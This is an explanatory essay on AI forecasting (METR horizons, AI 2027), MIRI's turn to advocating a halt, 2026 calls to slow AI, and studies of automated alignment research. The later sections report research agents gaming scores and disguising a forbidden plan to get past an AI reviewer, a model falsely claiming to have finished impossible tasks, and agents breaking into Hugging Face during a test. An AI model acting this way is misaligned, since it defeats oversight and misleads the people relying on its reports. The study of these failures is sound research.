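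Epoch AI, a research organisation founded in 2022, began collecting the data needed for such estimates. It tracks how much computation developers use and how their models score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to turn into a forecast because models soon reach the top of each benchmark, and a score of 60% on one isn't comparable to 60% on a harder one. METR therefore measured every task by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

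METR uses more than a hundred software tasks and has skilled people do them to find out how long they take. Each model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

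where *b* describes how sharply the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so the odds fall by a factor of 16 as the tasks become 16 times longer. This makes *b* equal to 1, and the odds are *h*/*t*. Since the odds are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, *h* is 60 minutes. With real data, the points do not lie exactly on a curve, so METR finds the curve that fits them best.

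A one-hour horizon is therefore less impressive than it may sound. This model fails half of all one-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

To get a doubling time, METR compares models released at different dates. In its January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a 5.33-fold increase, or about 2.4 doublings (log₂ 5.33), so the horizon doubled about every 113 days. METR fits a line through the leading models since 2024 instead of comparing only two, and in January this gave a doubling time of 89 days.

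In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Applying the full 20% reduction to the later figure in this example would lengthen the doubling time from 113 to 130 days. Such differences grow quickly with extrapolation. Over two years, the horizon becomes about 295 times longer at 89 days per doubling, but 49 times longer at 130 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post about the January figures, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

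METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, so the tasks stopped giving reliable measurements just when people most wanted them. The tasks are also cleaner than most work because a computer has to be able to score them. The human completion times come from people with general skills, and someone who already knows a project can be up to ten times faster.

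*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post by Ramez Naam, argues that the gap between tests and real work is much larger than tenfold. Using figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI, Naam found that the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's real figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. People who use METR's measurements to predict when AI will automate research therefore need a way to convert horizons on test tasks into horizons on real work, though Naam's comparison does not make the measurements themselves wrong.

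### AI 2027 and its grades

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the best-known forecast of the period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells a detailed story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team wrote it one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert comments, then threw the draft away and did it again. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

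Armstrong had made philosophers' predictions more plausible by weakening them. Kokotajlo's team instead made detailed predictions, which were less plausible. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), team member Eli Lifland explains that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely.

Kokotajlo already had some reputation for forecasting. In a 2021 blog post he had described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, with exceptions such as American limits on chip exports to China, which arrived about a year and a half earlier than he expected. The writer of Astral Codex Ten also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The 2021 post is limited evidence of skill, because it is a single success that people noticed partly because it had turned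 out well.

The new scenario was easier to judge because the team that wrote it had made numerical predictions. In early 2026 the team compared 15 of these with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

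The authors graded their own work, and the overall result depends on how they combined the answers. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, they averaged across categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They also found that they had drawn one of their original graphs wrongly. METR's 80% coding horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown by the erroneous line, but 1.04 times the pace their model actually gave.

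The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. METR then published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The project said that its starting figure would have been lower had it known about the trial. Within months, the forecasters had received the kind of feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters lacked.

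Frequent feedback also led the authors to keep revising their forecasts. Their expected dates moved later during 2025. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit a weakness in their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend should speed up, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. In August they therefore added two other methods, based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and wrote that they now felt "somewhat more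 confident".

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high in November 2026. The estimate was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after a year in which most measures had lagged behind it.

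All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The new forecast rested on several calculations. Most gave dates in 2027, but they shared much of their evidence. The forecasters could not say with confidence why their model had failed.

Naam's figures support the opposite conclusion, and he noted that Anthropic had made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Both findings may be right, because an AI that usually fails at an hour's work on its own can still speed up a researcher who checks it every few minutes. But anyone forecasting an AI that works without the researcher has to decide which measurement matters more.

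In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

### What a year of scored questions can settle

In the largest public test so far, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

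| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
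| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts of benchmark scores are respectable, and far better than the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined. The participants did worse on the wider effects of AI. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more optimistic about AI progress than nearly anyone else. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

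But readers could not tell from one year's scores whose views on AGI to trust. Epoch AI found no significant difference in scores between participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Two people can predict the same benchmark result and disagree about whether it brings AGI any closer. Lifland, who helped run the survey, thought some readers were concluding too much from individual rankings based on so few questions.

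The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the 2023 debate between sceptics and people worried about AI, surveys broader panels that include superforecasters and the kinds of experts governments usually consult. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, wrote in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* that he had been "underwhelmed" by both groups' accuracy on AI benchmarks. They often expected slower progress than occurred. He thought it was useful to document this but would be much more useful to know which experts to believe, which the institute was trying to find out.

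In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel about an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, so a looser definition does not explain the gap of about twenty years. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, but the report alone is unlikely to close a gap that size.

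The panel's past underestimates are a reason to expect AI earlier than its median forecast, though not necessarily as early as 2028. Confident predictions of very fast progress have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. It also marks as false a programmer's prediction, on which he offered to bet up to $100,000, that his system would reach AGI by the end of 2025.

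Forecasters now get quick feedback on their predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. They have also divided the problem into parts, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended. They still get no feedback on the step from these measurements to AGI, and they disagree mostly about that step. Similarly, participants in the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, but their disagreements were not about progress on those benchmarks.

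### Whether the effort is worth its cost

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, who signs as Marcus, argued that charitable donors should stop funding forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that effective altruists have put about $100 million and thousands of person-years into it. Donors to other causes can point to hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that passed or nearly passed, but Marcus knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought people kept forecasting because it is fun and lets them be right when others are wrong, while they believe they are doing good.

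Marcus's estimates are rough. He claimed that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, had received millions in grants, but accepted a correction from one of its members. People spent much of the time he counted on prediction markets about subjects other than AI, often in their spare time. If people able to do technical safety research had contributed only a third of 3,000 person-years, their 1,000 person-years would still exceed a year's work by the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. But nobody has measured how many forecasters could or would have done safety research instead.

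People had made the argument about lost labour before. In the discussion *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022), the worry was that a contest with large prizes for changing a funder's estimates of AI risk would draw people away from finding solutions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that he forecasts to improve his understanding of the world, and uses probabilities to weed out bad models. Another participant pointed out that if someone won the largest prize, the funder might put nearly all its effort into AI. A forecast that changes only one decision can therefore still be valuable if the person deciding has a lot of money.

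As examples of such influence, Rosenberg said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had commissioned research from his institute to guide its grants, and that the institute's tournament had helped prompt the funder to ask for proposals for better AI benchmarks. He said the institute had also informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check his strongest examples or tell whether the decisions improved. One reader thought the companies' policies were poor and doubted that the institute had improved them.

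The main funder has become less committed to forecasting as a separate cause. Open Philanthropy announced a grant programme for it in about 2024. By the time Marcus posted, Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated*. Forecasting projects can apparently still apply to its other funds, where they would compete with different kinds of work. Marcus expected at least $5 million a year to continue.

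A staff member at Founders Pledge, another organisation that funds forecasting, defended part of the work in the same discussion, speaking personally. They doubted that more precision was worth paying for, since no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. But when they investigated a grant to start a forecasting group at a security think tank, almost everyone they consulted saw good forecasts as a side effect of the work needed to make them, such as finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. On this view, donors are mainly paying for better habits of thought. This is plausible, but such habits are even harder to measure than accuracy.

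Lifland has produced both kinds of forecast, so his comments on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* are a useful check. He agreed that the record of short numerical forecasts was not great, and preferred work such as *AI 2027* that introduces new ways of thinking. Setting up the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey took him 18 hours, plus perhaps 20 to 60 from others, and he called the decision to do it "borderline". The survey was meant to establish how fast AI was moving relative to expectations and who predicted it well, not to guide important decisions directly.

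Marcus feared that *AI 2027* would do harm, because safety researchers would look like the boy who cried wolf if its dates passed. He offered to bet that robots would occupy less than a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032, nearly three years after the scenario has them filling large parts of the ocean. Lifland gave about a one-in-three chance that they would occupy at least that much. He shared the worry about credibility but thought many readers had understood the scenario as one possibility. In the later November update, the authors made 2027 their actual forecast and used it to call for a pause. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, they will find it much harder to say they were only describing a possibility.

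Whether a forecast date should change a technical researcher's plans depends on what else the researcher could do. Expected dates influenced Google DeepMind's preference for methods it could add quickly and MIRI's decision to give up its search for an alternative to deep learning. Both organizations were weighing a slow project against the time they thought was left. A researcher testing whether today's models sabotage code would probably run much the same experiment whether the forecast was 2028 or 2035.

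Zvi thought a plan was bad if it assumed more time than 2027 allows, or if it failed whenever AI took longer. Many plans can be checked against both cases without refining the forecast. A better estimate would still help people who have to divide money between a two-year project and a ten-year one.

The time that forecasting takes people may soon matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems as forecasters, and the trend in its results suggested that they could match the best humans within about a year. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. It would also produce so many forecasts that people could check its accuracy quickly, although they would have to wait as long as before to check those about AGI.

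## Arguing for a halt or giving the research to AI systems

Technical AI safety research has grown a great deal since 2013, but it could still come too late. People who expect developers to build superintelligent AI before anyone can align it have tried to gain time by persuading governments and companies to stop or slow AI development, and to get more research done in the time available by giving the work to AI systems. MIRI chose to argue for a halt, and so returned to the public outreach it had cut in 2013. Anthropic has been testing AI systems as alignment researchers, and by late 2026 its chief executive also wanted to slow development.

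### MIRI's return to public argument

In late 2021, MIRI released a discussion in which Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for a surprise that his view of the world did not allow for, and wanted people to be ready to use it. MIRI's staff thought most alignment researchers were working on subjects unrelated to the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Yudkowsky also thought a safe method would be useless if it took more than about two years longer than an unsafe one.

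Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied angrily that nearly everyone he knew outside MIRI's core staff thought people could align systems built with ordinary deep learning, though it might be very hard. He said he had never seen a good argument that it was impossible. He later apologised for his tone but still thought the issues mattered. Other readers answered that Yudkowsky had called success very unlikely, not impossible.

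One participant compared Yudkowsky to someone worried about ageing who is surrounded by people offering cancer treatments. Another imagined a team that wants to build a bridge to the Moon and starts by developing stronger metals. The team makes real progress and its towers get taller, but the Moon moves relative to the Earth, so no metal will ever be strong enough.

These comparisons explain how MIRI could see researchers' methods improve every year and still not become more hopeful. But everyone knows why a bridge to the Moon would fail, and Shimi was asking MIRI for an equally clear reason why alignment would. His appeal to the majority was not strong either, since people who think nobody can align deep learning systems are unlikely to spend their careers trying. As a test, another critic suggested that MIRI's senior staff spend an hour a month working on the problem with ordinary methods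 and publish the transcript, including the failures.

In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and communication ahead of research, a change it explained in a strategy update in January 2024. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them secure. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

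MIRI gave two reasons: it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader asked MIRI's new chief executive and the other guests for their probability of doom.

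MIRI considered its new strategy of policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew seemed even less likely to. It therefore had to compare small probabilities that nobody could measure. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her disagreement in the update. She thought that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and that government advisers and company leaders needed well-grounded technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. In 2013 MIRI had also used comparative advantage to justify leaving outreach to Oxford and Cambridge.

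Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a halt to allow time to make people more intelligent, for example by uploading human minds to computers. They thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should leave it to these enhanced minds. One reader objected that uploading was decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years away. If so, the halt would have to last for decades, far longer than in most later proposals.

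In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would take the resources people need to live and win the resulting conflict, leaving nobody alive to learn from the mistake. This is largely the argument Muehlhauser put to Hibbard in 2012, adapted to deep learning. It differs in how the AI goes wrong, since Muehlhauser's genie did exactly what its goal specified, while the AI in the book never acquires the intended goal.

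### Whether AI systems are single-minded

Dario Amodei had suggested in the 2011 call with Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse. By January 2026 he was chief executive of Anthropic and more worried. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in a 38-page essay that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he rejected what he called "doomerism", whose language often reminded him of religion or science fiction.

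He mainly objected that the pessimists assume, without admitting it, that a powerful AI must be obsessed with a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky complained that this misrepresented him. A LessWrong reader added that the pessimists had argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it, and that a system with complicated goals can still behave ruthlessly.

The cheating model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained gives Amodei some support, since it did not behave as if it cared only about reward. Chatbots that usually understand what people mean also give him some support. But people can still control these systems, and MIRI's prediction is about systems beyond human control.

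### Second thoughts about building a Friendly AI

MIRI's change of course also led people to ask whether its original plan had ever been good. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that the Singularity Institute was the one to do it. When he and Muehlhauser rewrote the organisation's bylaws in 2013, they compromised by saying that MIRI would build one only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary.

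Eli Tyre, a later participant in these discussions, recalled that MIRI made its goal more modest in about 2016, though he was not confident of the date. MIRI had hoped to design an AI that would run the long-term future according to human values. It now wanted a limited AI that people could correct, with just enough ability in science and engineering to stabilise the world, for instance by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People would then have time to think about everything else. MIRI's 2017 strategy followed this plan. MIRI hoped to gain this time with an AI before it looked to governments for it.

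Wei Dai, who had opposed the Institute's plan since 2004, argued in 2025 that the plan as it stood around 2013 was a mistake even given what people knew then. He thought a small team would face "illegible" safety problems, which its members could not recognise as problems. The team might solve everything on its list, become confident and switch the machine on. This extends his earlier point that a team which believes it has every answer is probably wrong. The argument also applies to an AI company that decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release.

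### The calls of 2026 to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, who writes a blog on software, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company. The statement says that society may need time to deal with new risks, but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

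The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or even a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi likewise reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination, which he strongly supports. The request is close to the off switch MIRI proposed in 2024, though many of the signatories are building the systems MIRI wanted to stop.

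The government could already delay individual products. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Controlling the speed of research inside the companies would be much harder, because a company can keep using a model internally without releasing it.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He still thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He had come to support a slowdown because AI systems were now helping to build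 their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He called the current models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well, and believed that even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

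He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators matter because a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. FairBot escaped the same dilemma by proving that its opponent would cooperate. Companies cannot prove this about each other, but an evaluator who watches a training run could at least report whether a rival is keeping its promise. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the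 ones choosing what to include and omit".

Other leaders agreed with Amodei. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki had written a few days earlier that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters.

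Governments were less willing. Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The newspaper had some basis for this, because Amodei also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. His last step requires China's cooperation, even though the rest of his plan is meant to keep China behind.

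In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation. He also wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. Zvi calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. He also thinks that by racing to build superintelligence, the company encourages others to race too.

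Amodei and MIRI both want more time, but they would use it differently. The extra year or two Amodei wants is valuable if experiments on current models teach researchers how to align later ones. But if Yudkowsky is right that the important failures appear only in systems too powerful to correct, researchers would mostly use that time to get better at handling models that posed no lethal danger.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

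Time is more useful if researchers can do more with it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more intelligent than themselves. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from these labels. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reaches 70%.

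Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The AI agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a model that Anthropic used in its products, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematical questions, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often right.

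A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which researchers already had tests, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small language model. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and saw one another's results. They had up to 48 hours and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

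Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

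For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because the agents could not have tuned their methods to the new ones.

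For comparison, 28 people with safety research experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Only the agents could test a method, see what went wrong and try again. For three of the seven behaviours, every human idea failed to score above zero or damaged the model's general abilities, and a researcher might have fixed such faults after seeing one result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better than it really was.

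Chen and colleagues found that AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed it. The study reports no methods from these attempts, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

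One experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of all ten behaviours, using only about 2,400 examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that particular score, and the ten behaviours cover only part of alignment.

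### Two papers that their judges rejected

Chen and colleagues told their agents exactly what to improve, while Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such exact instructions. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and more money for computing.

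The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they abandoned the promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personalities planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

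Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models may also do better. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is informative because both studies used the same model. It did well when people had already turned the question into a score, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. In Muehlhauser's terms, it was good at engineering but could not yet be trusted to make a vague question precise. Wen and colleagues likewise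 expect that the main difficulty for people will become designing tests that agents cannot exploit.

### Who can check an AI's safety research

Kirgis and colleagues could recognise the failures because experts had spent months on the same questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what happens when nobody has this advantage in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even if the AI doing the research is honest, it could lead people to deploy a dangerous successor.

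They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people often misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much stronger one. The kinds of result in this section differ in how much they depend on that sort of judgement.

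| Result | How people can check it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Go through it step by step | Whether the theorem describes the real system |
| An attack that defeats a safeguard | Run it again | Whether other attacks would work too |
| Better scores on tests of known bad behaviour | Use new tests and larger models | Whether the model behaves as well in actual use |
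| A claim that a model has no hidden goals | No direct test exists | How to weigh all the indirect evidence |

Chen and colleagues automated the third kind of work partly because it is comparatively safe to automate. Developers need the last kind before they release a very powerful system.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in an AI's research to be harder to find than errors in research by people. Developers train the AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. An AI can produce more papers than anyone has time to read, and it might eventually use arguments that no human can follow. Current models already misreport their work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed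 to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion when taken together. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share such an assumption.

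The plan to automate alignment depends on a chain of safety judgements, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. If each judgement has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%. This is a version of the successor problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied in 2013. Their agents needed a proof, while Bowkis and colleagues ask only for a reliable probability, but nobody yet knows how to obtain that either.

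In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and their mistake harmed no one before they corrected it. But a developer who is wrong about a superintelligence may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to prepare an AI for work that people cannot judge well. Developers could train it on similar tasks with known answers and hope that its skill carries over. Or they could divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check, such as by having two AI systems debate it. But some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods for combining the judgements do not handle shared errors. Researchers can at least practise by testing whether a method helps non-experts answer questions that experts can already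 answer. They can also give an AI problems that people solved after its training ended, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with unpublished papers.

Chen and colleagues also worry that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Developers can usually measure an improvement in ability much faster than that. This concern gives people who want to automate alignment research a reason to support a slowdown too. But the agents that test safety methods can also train more capable models, so anyone limiting automated AI research would have to specify which kind of work the limit covers.
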